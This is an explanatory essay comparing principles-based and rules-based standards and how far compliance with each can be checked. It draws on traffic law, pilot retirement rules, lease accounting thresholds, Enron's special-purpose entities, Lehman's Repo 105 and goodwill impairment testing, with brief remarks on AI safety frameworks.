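# Principles-based and rules-based standards, and how far compliance with each can be checked

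## What rules and principles are, and what makes compliance checkable

A standard, in the broad sense, is any written requirement used to judge conduct or a report. A rules-based standard settles its content in advance, so that everyone knows before acting what counts as a breach, while a principles-based standard states an aim and leaves whoever applies it to decide later what that aim requires. Lawmakers choose between the two when they write traffic law, accounting boards when they decide how companies should report a lease, and financial regulators when they tell banks how to treat customers. More recently, developers of advanced AI have faced the same choice in writing the safety commitments they publish about their own models.

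Traffic law contains both rules and principles. A 30 mph speed limit is a rule, because its content is fixed before anyone drives. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a principle, because it names a quality and leaves a court or an insurer to decide afterwards what that quality required in the circumstances. The speed limit is also a bright line, meaning a rule that depends on a number or a yes-or-no fact, so that a small change can change the result. A well-known example in accounting was the old US lease test, which depended on whether the payments reached 90 per cent of the asset's value. Many lawyers call a principle a "standard", while accountants use that word for anything their boards issue, precise or vague. The accountants' usage is more convenient for comparing the two forms.

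A driver can comply with the speed limit but not the duty of care, or the other way round. Someone who passes a school at 28 mph in thick fog keeps to the limit but probably breaches the duty, while someone doing 34 mph on an empty road at four in the morning breaks the limit but may be driving with due care.

Most real requirements lie between pure rules and pure principles. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar pair of driving examples to explain how governments might regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. It describes a spectrum on which hybrids are much more common than pure cases. One of its sample rules, which would require a developer to evaluate a frontier system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, is a hybrid on a close reading. Whether the developer ran an evaluation before the release date is a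 yes-or-no fact, but deciding whether the tests were thorough enough to count as an evaluation takes judgment, as applying a principle does.

Drafters mix the forms in other ways too. The EU's AI Act uses a precise threshold to decide who must meet a requirement that calls for judgment. Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic involved) must assess and reduce the risks. As Schuett and colleagues point out, computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, and capability is only a proxy for risk, so the threshold works as a first filter. The UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) instead set eleven broad Principles for Businesses, with more detailed rules and guidance under them.

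### Three qualities that pull against each other

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Colin Diver named three qualities of a well-drafted requirement. Transparency, which here refers to clear wording rather than openness, means that the words have a well-defined meaning that everyone in the relevant community accepts. Accessibility means that people can apply the requirement to a concrete situation without excessive effort. Congruence means that the resulting conduct matches the policy behind the requirement.

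Diver's main example is the retirement of airline pilots. An imaginary policymaker wants a pilot to stop flying once the expected cost of the accidents the pilot might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. Diver drafted the requirement three ways. One version, the closest to the US regulation of the time, bars anyone who has turned sixty from flying commercial aircraft. Another bars anyone who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third refers to tables that list every disqualifying combination of age, experience, hours in the air, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

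The age limit is the most clearly worded version, but it fits its purpose poorly. It grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may let some fly who should not. The unreasonable-risk version is short and seems close to what the policymaker wants, but two medical examiners could interpret it quite differently. The tables may separate safe pilots from unsafe ones accurately and leave little room for dispute, but they take a good deal of work to use.

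Fixing one problem in a rule tends to create another. If the drafter exempts sixty-year-olds who are "reasonably healthy", the rule becomes vague again. An exemption for those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. Listing the factors that make a risk unreasonable, such as age, alertness and skill, adds little clarity unless each factor has a fixed weight, and fixing the weights leads back to the tables. Diver also gave a deliberately absurd example, a ban on pilots whose surname ends in a vowel, which every checker would apply in the same way but which would serve no purpose.

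*Making a success of Principles-based regulation* (Black, Hopper and Band, 2007) makes a similar analysis for UK financial services, using the handling of customers' orders to trade securities. Its bright line requires a firm to execute every order of under 10,000 securities within one business day. Its principle requires the firm to pay due regard to its customers' interests and treat them fairly. Its detailed rule keeps the one-day limit but defines a customer, an order and a business day, and states when a large order may take longer. The paper rates each form for ease, certainty, fit and "creative compliance", which means keeping to the letter of a requirement while defeating its purpose. For instance, a firm could escape the bright line by bundling small orders together until they pass 10,000.

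| Form of requirement | Ease of application | Fit with purpose | Certainty | Scope for creative compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright line | High | Low | High | High |
| Principle | Depends | High | Depends | Low |
| Detailed rule | Low | High | High | High |

These ratings are the opinion of an academic and two practising lawyers and are not based on measurement. The detailed rule's high rating for fit also assumes that its drafter picked the right conditions. The two entries that read "depends" reflect Black and colleagues' argument that a requirement is certain when the firm, the regulator and the court agree on what it means, whether its wording is long or short. For example, a lawyer knows exactly what it means for a contract to need "consideration" (each side must give something of value), but most other people do not. Diver had similarly argued that if everyone in aviation came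 to understand "unreasonable risk" as "older than 60", the vague rule for pilots would be as clear as the age limit.

Where that common understanding is missing, critics object to how both regulators and firms can use principles. In the Sydney lecture *Principles based regulation*, Black (2007) reports the charges that regulators can use principles to judge firms retrospectively and that firms can use them to slide back to the minimum they can get away with.

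### What each form costs

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice between rules and principles, which he calls standards, as largely a question of when to work out what conduct is right. Anyone writing a rule has to do this in advance for all the situations the rule will cover, which takes research and often bargaining. Diver expected boards with many members and divergent values to favour open-ended wording, since it is easier to agree on "reasonable" than on a number. Writing a principle postpones most of this work until cases arise. People subject to the principle then spend time and money predicting how a court will read it, and the court has to work out what it required. Rules therefore cost more to write and principles cost more to apply, so the better choice depends heavily on how many cases there will be.

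An invented example makes the relation concrete. Suppose a rule costs $10m to write and $5,000 for each case in which someone has to apply it, while a principle costs $1m to write and $50,000 per case. For *n* cases the totals are:

- rule: $10,000,000 + $5,000 × *n*
- principle: $1,000,000 + $50,000 × *n*

The rule costs $9m more at the start but saves $45,000 on every case, so both total $11m when *n* is 9,000,000 ÷ 45,000, or 200. After 50 cases the principle has cost $3.5m and the rule $10.25m, but after 1,000 cases the principle has cost $51m and the rule $15m. By this arithmetic, speed limits are an obvious candidate for a rule, because drivers choose a speed so many times a day. Diver found a similar pattern in the penalty policies of four US agencies, where the Mine Safety and Health Administration had both the largest caseload and the clearest penalty standard.

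The break-even figure of 200 cases leaves out the cost of rewriting the rule and the cost of mistakes. A rule may need rewriting when its industry changes. If a rewrite costs another $10m and the principle can stay as it is, the new rule needs about 222 further cases to pay for itself, so a rule that goes out of date every hundred cases never breaks even. Suppose also that the poor fit of the rule costs society an average of $20,000 per case more than the errors made under the principle. The saving per case then falls to $25,000, and the break-even point rises to 360 cases, even without any rewrites.

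Principles also lead to errors, because people misread vague words, though Diver thought greater precision might simply replace mistakes in applying a requirement with mistakes in drafting it. Kaplow argued that where people can work out more cheaply how a rule applies to what they plan to do, their conduct is more likely to reflect its content than that of a principle, whose content is settled only after they act. If a breach does serious harm, this effect on conduct may matter more than the entire cost of drafting the rule. Applying a principle can also become cheaper over time, as decisions accumulate and later parties look them up, which makes the principle somewhat more like a rule.

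Kaplow also separated how finely a requirement distinguishes between kinds of behaviour from whether someone supplies that detail before or after the conduct. The usual contrast treats these as one, and he set out the distinction again in *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012). Diver's tables and a medical board that weighs the same measurements pilot by pilot could be equally detailed, and would then differ only in timing. The age limit fits badly because it is crude, and a board that looked only at age would do just as badly, however much discretion it had on paper. So people who complain that rules are rigid are often objecting to simple rules, and a more elaborate rule may solve the problem if someone is willing to pay for writing and applying it.

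None of this yields a general preference for one form. Diver thought the right degree of precision varied by requirement, and he offered only tendencies. He expected prohibitions to be fairly precise, since the whole regulated public has to read them. He expected looser wording for licences, where officials try to predict how an applicant will behave, and for penalties, which a few officials apply after a breach has been established.

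### Two questions behind checkability

Such cost comparisons are based on the assumption that someone can apply the requirement and get an answer. Checkability is the degree to which independent, competent checkers can get the evidence and would reach the same verdict on it.

Researchers can measure agreement. Diver suggested giving hypothetical cases to a random sample of the people a requirement addresses. The rate at which their answers match one another would measure its transparency, the rate at which they match the answers the drafter wanted would measure its congruence, and the time they take would measure its accessibility. He regarded these as expensive proxies at best. The proposal still helps separate agreement from correctness, since a panel of checkers could agree about the surname ban every time, even if their answers were not the ones its drafter wanted.

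The best-known evidence against assuming that precise wording produces more agreement comes from nursing homes. Australia's national government judged homes against 31 standards that focused on outcomes, some of them comparatively subjective. *The Reliability and Validity of Nursing Home Services* (Braithwaite, Braithwaite and colleagues, 1991) reports 19 tests of the reliability (whether a measure gives consistent results) and validity (whether it measures what it should) of ratings against these standards. The tests gave very strong support for reliability overall, with doubts about some standards, and more limited support for validity. In interviews for *Progress in assessing the quality of Australian nursing home care* (Braithwaite, Braithwaite and colleagues, 1992), most of the directors of nursing from 410 homes considered the standards clear.

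Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, concluded more broadly that regulators do not necessarily enforce precise rules more reliably than vague ones. They described a paradox in which trying to make one part of the law more reliable makes the whole body of law less reliable. A long checklist could have this effect if no inspector has time to finish it and each one checks different items. The evidence is limited because it comes from one circle of researchers and one kind of institution. Inspectors who repeatedly visit the same sort of home also have ample opportunity to develop the shared understanding on which, according to Black and colleagues, the certainty of a principle depends. Checkers in a new field, without that history, may agree much less.

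A checker's access to evidence depends on who holds the records, whether the checker has a legal right or an invitation to see them, and sometimes whether anyone kept a record at all. It has little to do with how the requirement is worded, so both precise and vague requirements occur with and without accessible evidence.

A duty to file annual accounts by a fixed date does well on both. The filing is public, and nobody disputes the calendar.

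A town might require new buildings to be in keeping with the character of their street. The evidence is easy to get, because anyone can walk past and look, but two experienced planners may still disagree about whether a building complies.

Suppose an AI developer promises never to release a model that scores above 20 per cent on a particular in-house test of hacking ability. Competent checkers with access to the test log would all reach the same verdict. But the log stays on the company's servers, so outsiders have only the company's word for the score. The exact figure makes the promise look much easier to check than it is.

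Compliance is hardest to check when the requirement is vague and the evidence is private. One outcome the FSA set out in 2006 was that consumers could be confident that fair treatment was central to a firm's corporate culture. Most evidence of a firm's culture, such as internal emails and bonus decisions, is inside the firm, and competent people with full access to it might still weigh it differently. Black and colleagues remarked that it was unclear how the FSA would measure such outcomes, or how it expected firms to.

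Clearer wording might settle the argument about the façade, but it would not help with the hidden test log. For that, outsiders need a right of inspection or a checker whom both sides trust. Diver recommended especially clear wording for offences that are easy to conceal, such as overfishing and the unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals. A clear catch limit does spare the inspector an argument once the fish have been weighed, but somebody still has to board the boat to inspect the catch.

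### Who writes, applies and checks

Accounting has the most developed arrangements for having someone check compliance. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes the standards that make up US GAAP. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), also private, writes IFRS, which most other large markets use. A company's managers and finance staff, whom accountants call preparers, apply the standards when they draw up the financial statements and make the estimates in them. An outside audit firm, which the company pays, examines the books and gives an opinion on whether the statements comply. The auditor can see contracts and ledgers that investors cannot. Public authorities enforce the standards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decides what accounting listed companies must use, relies on the FASB to write most of it,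 and can bring cases against companies, executives and auditors. The IASB has no power to punish anyone, so national regulators enforce IFRS.

UK conduct regulation, which covers how financial firms deal with their customers and behave in markets, gives more of these jobs to a single body. The FSA, and from 2013 its successor the Financial Conduct Authority, wrote requirements, supervised firms and penalised breaches.

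An AI safety framework is a frontier developer's policy for identifying, assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. The developer writes and applies the policy itself, and keeps most of the evidence of whether it has complied. However, laws such as California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, now require large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

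## How precise thresholds are worked around in leases and off-balance-sheet deals

A company that needs an aircraft or a warehouse can borrow money and buy it, or lease it by paying rent to the owner (the lessor). If the company borrows, its balance sheet, which lists what it owns and owes on a given day, shows both the asset and the loan. Until 2019, a company that leased could often keep both the asset and the lease obligation off its balance sheet. It reported the rent as an expense each year and listed its future commitments in the explanatory notes to its financial statements.

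Managers care about the difference because lenders, investors and bonus schemes use ratios taken from the balance sheet. Suppose an invented company has assets of $5m, debt of $2m, equity (the owners' share) of $3m and a yearly profit of $500,000. A lease that adds $906,000 to both assets and debt raises its ratio of debt to equity from 0.67 to 0.97 and cuts its return on assets from 10 per cent to about 8.5 per cent, even if profit stays the same. If a loan agreement caps debt at 90 per cent of equity, recording the lease is enough to put the company in breach.

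Keeping leases off the balance sheet can greatly change a company's financial ratios. A research review from the IFRS Foundation, the IASB's parent body, describes a study that recalculated the accounts of a small matched set of companies as if their leases were on the balance sheet. Return on assets fell by 34 per cent among heavy users of leases and by 10 per cent among light users. Debt to equity rose by 191 per cent among heavy users and by 47 per cent among light users.

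### Four tests and one worked lease

The FASB's lease standard of 1976, SFAS 13, started from a principle. A lease that passes substantially all the benefits and risks of ownership to the user (the lessee) should appear in the accounts as a purchase with borrowed money. To apply the principle, the FASB set four tests, and a lease that met any one of them was a "capital lease", which went on the balance sheet:

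- the lease transfers ownership to the lessee by the end of its term;
- the lease lets the lessee buy the asset at a price well below its expected value at that date;
- the lease runs for at least 75 per cent of the asset's estimated economic life;
- the present value of the minimum lease payments is at least 90 per cent of the asset's fair value, which is roughly its market price.

A lease that met none of these tests was an "operating lease" and was disclosed in the notes rather than recorded on the balance sheet. Present value is what a future payment is worth today at a given interest rate, called the discount rate.

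The international standard of the time, IAS 17, had almost the same aim but set no percentages. Accountants had to decide whether a lease transferred substantially all the risks and rewards of ownership. The signs they looked for included a term covering the "major part" of the asset's life and payments worth "substantially all" of its fair value.

Suppose a company leases a machine worth $1,000,000 for seven years, paying equal rent at the end of each year, and the lease neither transfers ownership nor contains a cheap purchase option. The machine lasts ten years, so the lease covers 70 per cent of its life, which is below the 75 per cent threshold. The lease's classification then depends on the 90 per cent test. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, the present value of the seven payments is the annual rent multiplied by (1 − 1.08⁻⁷) ÷ 0.08, or about 5.206.

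| Yearly rent | Discount rate | Present value | Share of fair value | Treatment under SFAS 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $174,000 | 8% | $905,900 | 90.6% | On the balance sheet |
| $172,000 | 8% | $895,500 | 89.5% | Off |
| $174,000 | 8.5% | $890,600 | 89.1% | Off |

Cutting the rent by $2,000 a year, a little over 1 per cent, keeps about $906,000 of debt off the balance sheet. The company can get the same result without renegotiating the rent if it can justify a discount rate half a percentage point higher.

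SFAS 13 restricted the lessee's choice of discount rate. According to Imhoff and Thomas (1988), in *Economic Consequences of Accounting Standards*, the lessee had to use the lower of the rate implicit in the lease and the rate it would pay to borrow the purchase price. But the implicit rate depends on what the lessor expects the machine to be worth at the end of the lease. With rent of $174,000, an expected value of about $161,000 after seven years gives a rate of 8 per cent, while about $194,000 gives 8.5 per cent. Nobody can know which value is right when the lease is signed. A lessee that could not find out the lessor's estimate used its own borrowing rate, which might also be an estimate.

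The 75 per cent test also required a judgment about how long the asset would last. If the accountant expects the machine to last nine years rather than ten, a seven-year lease covers 77.8 per cent of its life and becomes a capital lease whatever the rent. A textbook chapter, *Operating Leases versus Capital Leases*, makes the same point with a leased aeroplane. If the lease included an option to extend, someone also had to decide whether the extra years counted.

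Two auditors who accept the same life, value and discount rate will calculate the same percentage and agree on the result. But the inputs come from the company, and the auditors may disagree about them. An auditor who prefers a discount rate of 8 per cent may find it hard to show that 8.5 is wrong. A numerical threshold makes the calculation easy to check and leaves the estimates behind it about as open as they would be under a principle. It also makes small differences in those estimates matter far more.

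The looser wording of IAS 17 did not stop companies from arranging leases to suit their accounts either. The IASB staff paper *Overall assessment of IFRS 16 and finalising decisions in this PIR* (2026) records a credit-rating agency's view that there is now significantly less structuring than under IAS 17, when companies used judgment to classify leases. This is one agency's impression, but it suggests that companies also try to work around a principle when it has a large effect on their accounts.

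### How much stayed off the balance sheet

After the Enron scandal, Congress ordered a study of off-balance-sheet arrangements. In June 2005, SEC staff reported on the filings of 200 companies, the 100 largest and 100 chosen at random. These companies had committed about $206 billion to operating leases and $16 billion to capital leases. Extrapolating to roughly 10,100 listed companies, the staff estimated that about $1.25 trillion of operating-lease payments were off the balance sheet.

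That total is the undiscounted sum of future payments. In the staff's illustration, equal payments over five to ten years at 8 per cent would be worth between 80 and 67 per cent of their sum, which would put the hidden debt near $0.8 to $1 trillion. Many of these leases were probably ordinary rentals not arranged for accounting reasons, so the estimate measures how much debt the standard left out, not how much companies avoided reporting.

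The staff also stated that leases clustered just short of the bright lines, and that structuring them had become an industry involving lawyers, banks, accountants and insurers. They had no count of leases at 89 per cent, because their lease figures came from tables in company filings, which give totals and not the terms of each contract. The claim about clustering therefore relies on the staff's experience of how companies applied the standard.

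Practitioners wrote openly about working around the lease rules. *Is Lessee Accounting Working?*, an article on SFAS 13, describes the 90 per cent test as the main obstacle to keeping a lease off the books. It adds that negotiators commonly produced leases that counted as a financing for the lessor but an operating lease for the lessee. The lessor could achieve this by buying insurance on the asset's value at the end of the lease, because the insured amount counted towards the 90 per cent in the lessor's calculation but not in the lessee's.

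The introduction of the threshold provides better evidence that it changed behaviour. Before SFAS 13, most companies with capital leases reported them only in the notes. Imhoff and Thomas compared companies before and after the change, using the earlier notes to predict how much the standard would affect each one. Companies that had disclosed more capital leases cut them sharply and took on more operating leases. They also leased less overall, raised equity and reduced ordinary debt. The notes had already disclosed the obligations, so much of this reaction was to the figures moving onto the balance sheet. Managers had warned that the change would put companies in breach of their loan agreements, and the FASB at first allowed them until 1981 to bring old leases onto the balance sheet, though the SEC shortened the period.

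Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Reporting and Non-Reporting Incentives in Leasing*, dispute that accounting is a main reason for leasing. They studied US airlines, including private ones that had to file accounts with the Department of Transportation, and a broad sample of public companies. Leasing was more common among companies with riskier finances, more volatile business and lower tax rates. After controlling for such factors, they found that public airlines used operating leases no more than private ones, and that airlines did not increase their use of them around the time they went public. A change in bankruptcy law gave lenders on some newer aircraft repossession rights similar to those of lessors, and the aircraft it covered were 12 per cent less likely to be on operating leases.

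Caskey and Ozel also calculate that a company would have to move 9 per cent of its assets into leases to improve its return on assets by a tenth, which is another reason for doubt. However, this evidence concerns how much companies lease and why. A company may lease aircraft because it is short of credit and then negotiate the last $2,000 of rent with the 90 per cent threshold in mind. Caskey and Ozel accept that adjusting leases near the threshold could matter for a company that already leases heavily. The most likely reading of the two studies is that tax, law and flexibility explain most leasing, while the accounting standard influenced the terms and the choice between lease types.

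### Synthetic leases and Enron's 3 per cent

Companies could also use the tests to effectively buy a building without reporting debt for it. In a synthetic lease, a company counted as a tenant in its accounts but as the owner for tax, so it could still deduct interest and depreciation. Caskey and Ozel note that these deals counted as secured borrowing for tax but as true leases in bankruptcy.

In an invented example, a financing vehicle borrows most of the $100m it pays for a headquarters, which a company leases for five years at $6m a year, enough to cover interest at 6 per cent. At the end the company may buy the building for $100m, which is not a bargain price, or sell it and make good any shortfall up to $86m. The lease covers a small part of the building's life. Discounted at 6 per cent, the rent has a present value of $25.3m and the guarantee $64.3m, or 89.5 per cent of the building's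 price in total. The company passes every test, yet the financiers lose money only if the building sells for less than $14m.

The financing vehicle in such deals was usually a special-purpose entity, or SPE, a company set up only to hold particular assets or carry out one transaction. If the tenant had to consolidate the SPE, meaning add the SPE's assets and debts to its own, the building and loan would return to its balance sheet. A company generally consolidates another that it controls through votes, but voting control means little in an SPE because its founding documents settle almost everything it will do. Even so, accepted practice let a sponsor avoid consolidation if an independent investor held the votes and had made a "substantive" investment, which accountants generally took to mean 3 per cent of the SPE's assets. With $3m from such an investor, an SPE could borrow $97m, and the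 sponsor could keep the whole $100m off its books while bearing most of the risk.

The energy company Enron used this practice extensively. Its purchase of a stake in an investment partnership called JEDI shows how the threshold worked. The investigation that Enron's board commissioned from William Powers described the deal in 2002. Enron had kept JEDI off its balance sheet because it shared control with the Californian public pension fund CalPERS. When CalPERS wanted to leave in 1997, Chewco, a new SPE run by an Enron employee, bought the fund's share for $383m.

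Chewco raised $240m from a bank loan that Enron guaranteed and $132m from an advance by JEDI itself. The remaining amount, about $11.5m, was exactly the 3 per cent that Chewco needed from outside investors. Nearly all of it came from Barclays, as loans documented to resemble equity. Barclays asked for cash collateral, and JEDI supplied $6.6m. That left at most $4.9m of outside money at risk, or about 1.3 per cent, so Chewco failed the test.

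Enron conceded this in November 2001 and restated its past accounts to consolidate Chewco and JEDI. The correction added between $561m and $711m to its debt for each year from 1997 to 2000 and removed $405m of profit over the four years. The 3 per cent threshold made the breach easy to prove once investigators had seen the collateral agreement, but was no help before then. The head of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, told Congress that Enron had not given the auditors that information.

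The SEC staff described another Enron deal, in which the percentage was not the only problem. Enron held shares in an internet company, Rhythms NetConnections, that had risen about thirtyfold, and an agreement prevented it from selling them. To guard against a fall in their price, Enron bought protection from an SPE whose main asset was Enron's own stock. If both share prices fell together, the SPE could not pay. Consolidating the SPE would have cancelled out the protection, since Enron would in effect have insured itself. By leaving the SPE out of its accounts, Enron could report gains that offset its losses on the shares.

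Enron's bankruptcy examiner concluded that without such techniques the company would have reported debt of $22.1bn for 2000, not $10.2bn. Some of the difference came from methods that did not depend on the 3 per cent threshold, including circular commodity trades that were in substance loans.

The FASB responded in 2003 with Interpretation 46(R), which bases consolidation on who bears most of an SPE's potential gains and losses. This test was closer to the purpose of consolidation, but two years later the SEC staff reported that advisers were already building structures to get around it. The FASB had kept the voting test for most other companies, which created a boundary between the two tests that some deals straddled.

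### Lehman's Repo 105

The investment bank Lehman Brothers used a number that an accounting standard had given only as an example. Banks finance themselves with repurchase agreements, or repos, in which they hand over securities for cash and promise to buy them back shortly afterwards at a slightly higher price. A repo is in substance a secured loan, and banks normally account for it as one.

Under the FASB's standard SFAS 140, the bank had to treat the deal as a loan if it kept effective control of the securities. One condition was that the cash it received would cover substantially all the cost of buying replacements if the other side failed to return them. The FASB's explanation mentioned typical repos, with cash of up to 98 per cent of the securities' value, as falling within this condition. Lehman inferred that a deal with noticeably less cash would fall outside it. It therefore handed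 over $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, a ratio of 95.2 per cent. For each $100, the steps were as follows:

1. Just before the end of a quarter, Lehman transferred $105 of securities for $100 in cash and agreed to buy them back about a week later for $100 plus interest.
2. It recorded a sale, replacing the $105 of securities with $100 of cash and a $5 claim for its right to get them back.
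3. It used the cash to repay other debts, so its reported assets and debts each fell by $100.
4. After the quarter ended it borrowed again, paid the $100 plus interest and took the securities back.

With an ordinary repo, Lehman would have kept the securities on its balance sheet and recorded the $100 as a new loan, so using the cash to repay old debt would have left its total borrowing unchanged.

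Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, reported in 2010 that Lehman's Repo 105 deals removed $38.6bn of assets from its balance sheet at the end of 2007, $49.1bn in the first quarter of 2008 and $50.4bn in the second. Lehman's reported net leverage, the ratio of its adjusted assets to its equity, was 12.1 in that second quarter and would have been 13.9 without the deals. Accounting for the deals as sales also required a legal opinion that the transfer was a true sale. Lehman could not get one from a US law firm, so it used an opinion under English law and ran the deals through its London subsidiary.

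Repo 105 cost more than an ordinary repo, and Valukas found no business purpose for it beyond shrinking the reported balance sheet. He left open whether the accounting met the terms of SFAS 140, but criticised Lehman for not telling investors about the deals and for publishing misleading leverage figures. Because the duty not to mislead is a principle, he could reach this view without settling what "substantially all" meant. In 2011 the FASB removed the condition about replacement cost, so a bank can no longer account for a repo as a sale by taking too little cash.

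### What changed in 2019

The FASB's ASC 842 and the IASB's IFRS 16 took effect for listed companies in 2019 and brought most leases onto the lessee's balance sheet. The lessee now records an asset for its right to use the property and a liability for the present value of the rent. IFRS 16 has a single model for lessees. The FASB kept the division between operating leases and finance leases (formerly called capital leases), but for lessees it mainly affects how the expense appears in the income statement.

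ASC 842 also replaced the percentages in the classification tests with "major part" and "substantially all", much like the wording of IAS 17. Its implementation guidance still describes the old thresholds of 75 and 90 per cent as one reasonable way to apply those words. Companies can therefore keep using them, but a lease whose payments have a present value of 89.5 per cent of the asset's fair value now goes on the balance sheet too.

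For the machine in the earlier example, with rent of $174,000, raising the discount rate from 8 to 8.5 per cent used to remove the entire $905,900 liability from the balance sheet. Now it reduces the liability to $890,600, a difference of 1.7 per cent. Choosing the right rate is as hard as before, but a company gains much less by skewing the choice.

Some contracts still fall outside the definition of a lease liability, and one of the limits is numeric. BDO's *Lease Accounting (Topic 842)*, a guide for technology companies, explains that a company can leave leases of 12 months or less off its balance sheet. A shop that commits to ten years at $100,000 a year records a liability of about $671,000 at a discount rate of 8 per cent. If it instead signs for one year and expects to renew, it may record no liability, unless its accountants judge that renewal is reasonably certain.

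A contract can also fall outside the lease rules if it is for a service, because a lease must give the customer control over an identified asset. A retailer that hires 50 specified lorries and decides where they go probably has a lease. If it pays a haulage firm to deliver a certain number of pallets in whatever lorries the firm chooses, it is buying a service, and the future payments stay off the balance sheet.

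Rent that varies with sales or usage also stays off the balance sheet, although rent linked to an inflation index or an interest rate is included. In 2010 the FASB proposed to include variable rent, but companies objected that they could not estimate it reliably. Heese, Shin and Wang (2023), in *Variable Leases under ASC 842*, tested that objection on large US companies. They found that variable lease costs were nearly as persistent from year to year as fixed ones. When revenue fell steeply, by about half on average, variable costs fell by only about 7 per cent. Using a method they call conservative, they estimated that including these leases would add about $281bn of debt across their sample, or 7.7 per cent for the average company. Leaving out variable rent matters much more in some industries. Press reports they cite put it at 77 per cent of Southwest Airlines' total lease costs in 2018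 and 48 per cent of Delta's.

Researchers still disagree about whether companies have moved towards these thresholds on purpose. Ma and Thomas (2023), in *Economic consequences of operating lease recognition*, found that after the FASB issued the new standard, lessees used fewer long-term operating leases and more short-term ones, and bought more assets outright. This resembles the response to SFAS 13 forty years earlier. Heese and colleagues also found that operating lease commitments fell, by about 4 per cent, but they attribute the fall to more careful bookkeeping. Companies had to review their contracts to apply the new standard, and many may have found that their old figures wrongly included variable rent.

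In support, they show that financially distressed companies, which have the most to gain from hiding debt, did not cut their commitments more than others. The commitments also became less sensitive to revenue, as expected if companies had taken variable rent out of them. Distress is only one possible motive, though, and Heese and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to lease contracts. Both explanations could be true, and outright purchases are hard to explain as a bookkeeping correction.

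Investors had apparently already allowed for much of the lease debt that the old treatment left off the balance sheet. Heese and colleagues found that reported debt to equity rose by 21 to 25 per cent after the change, while equity betas, which measure how risky the market considers a share, rose by only 1.7 to 5 per cent. They found no sign that betas or credit ratings reflect variable leases. Borrowers reacted more strongly to the new figures. The Kenan Institute's *Capital Structure Effects Associated with the New Lease Accounting Standard* (2022) reports that affected companies cut their existing debt by 7 to 10 per cent relative to others.

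The IASB spent 2025 and 2026 reviewing IFRS 16. Some respondents pointed to short terms, service contracts and variable rent as remaining ways to structure a deal, and one rating agency suspected that variable rent had become more common. Most were concerned about how much judgment goes into discount rates and lease terms. In July 2026 all 12 board members agreed that the standard was working as intended overall, according to the IASB's *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 16 Leases* (2026). They also agreed to look for ways to reduce its running costs, which were higher than expected. One option is to let companies use a simplified discount rate instead of estimating their own borrowing cost. A prescribed rate would be easier to check but would fit each company's circumstances less closely.

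## How auditors and regulators check accounting judgments

Companies still have to estimate discount rates for their leases under the 2019 standards. An auditor can compare such a rate with what banks charge the company for a loan. Other estimates in company accounts, such as goodwill, have no outside reference of that kind.

When one company buys another, it usually pays more than the separate assets are worth after subtracting debts. It records the excess as an asset called goodwill, which represents things like loyal customers, skilled staff and expected savings. Under SFAS 142, which the FASB issued in 2001, companies stopped writing off goodwill in yearly instalments. They now test it for impairment, meaning a fall in its value below the recorded amount, and report a loss if they find one.

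### One estimate from start to finish

Suppose a company paid $520m for a business, of which $370m was for identifiable net assets and $150m was goodwill. A year later, its accounts still record the business at $520m. In simplified form, the impairment test compares that figure with what the business is worth now, and any shortfall is a loss that reduces the goodwill.

The business has no market price, so the finance staff estimate its value from a forecast. They expect it to produce $40m of cash next year and that amount to grow at a steady rate *g* every year after that. With a discount rate *r*, the value is $40m ÷ (*r* − *g*).

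| Discount rate | Growth rate | Estimated value | Loss to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | $571m | None |
| 10% | 2% | $500m | $20m |
| 11% | 3% | $500m | $20m |
| 11% | 2% | $444m | $76m |

All four pairs of assumptions could be reasonable for an ordinary business. Even a finance director with no financial stake in the result could only say that the loss is between zero and $76m, and one whose bonus depends on profit has a reason to choose the first row.

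In a 2003 study of accounting standards, SEC staff advised companies and auditors to record the facts, the alternatives they considered, the treatment they chose and why they rejected the others. The staff wanted these records made at the time of the decision, because a memo written after a dispute has begun is much weaker evidence of what the company thought.

The auditor can check conclusively whether the division is correct and whether the $520m agrees with the ledger. For the forecast, the auditor can compare earlier forecasts with later results and check whether the growth rate matches the budget that the board approved. If the company told its bank to expect growth of 1 per cent, a forecast of 3 per cent will be hard to defend. But if all the documents are consistent with anything from 2 to 3 per cent, the auditor can conclude only that the company's figure is reasonable. The audit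 opinion reflects this limit by stating that the accounts as a whole "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position under GAAP, without certifying each estimate as correct. SEC rules also require the auditor to tell the audit committee, the directors who oversee financial reporting, about alternative treatments discussed with management.

A regulator may reopen the question later, when it knows more than the auditor did. SEC staff review company filings, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the work of audit firms. If, for example, the business brings in only $28m the next year, it is then worth $400m at a discount rate of 10 per cent and growth of 3 per cent, and the company writes off $120m of goodwill.

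The later loss does not prove that the first estimate was wrong. A recession may have started, or a competitor may have cut its prices. The value also depended on what the managers would do next, such as which branches they closed. The SEC staff thought an enforcement case should depend on whether the facts and circumstances available at the time supported the judgment, although they accepted that companies had good reason to worry about being judged in hindsight. A court can consider the same question with more evidence, including emails and testimony. It might find that managers used a forecast they did not believe, which is a much firmer finding than that the forecast was too high.

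Share prices provide some outside evidence about the value of goodwill. If the stock market values a company at less than its recorded equity, some of its goodwill has probably lost value. But the share price reflects the whole company, not just one acquired business, and managers can reply that they know about prospects that investors have not yet seen. Outsiders without access to the managers' forecasts have little way of testing that claim.

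### The SEC staff's proposal for a middle course

After Enron and other accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required the SEC's staff to study whether the United States should adopt principles-based accounting. The staff concluded that it should, but only with a particular kind of principle.

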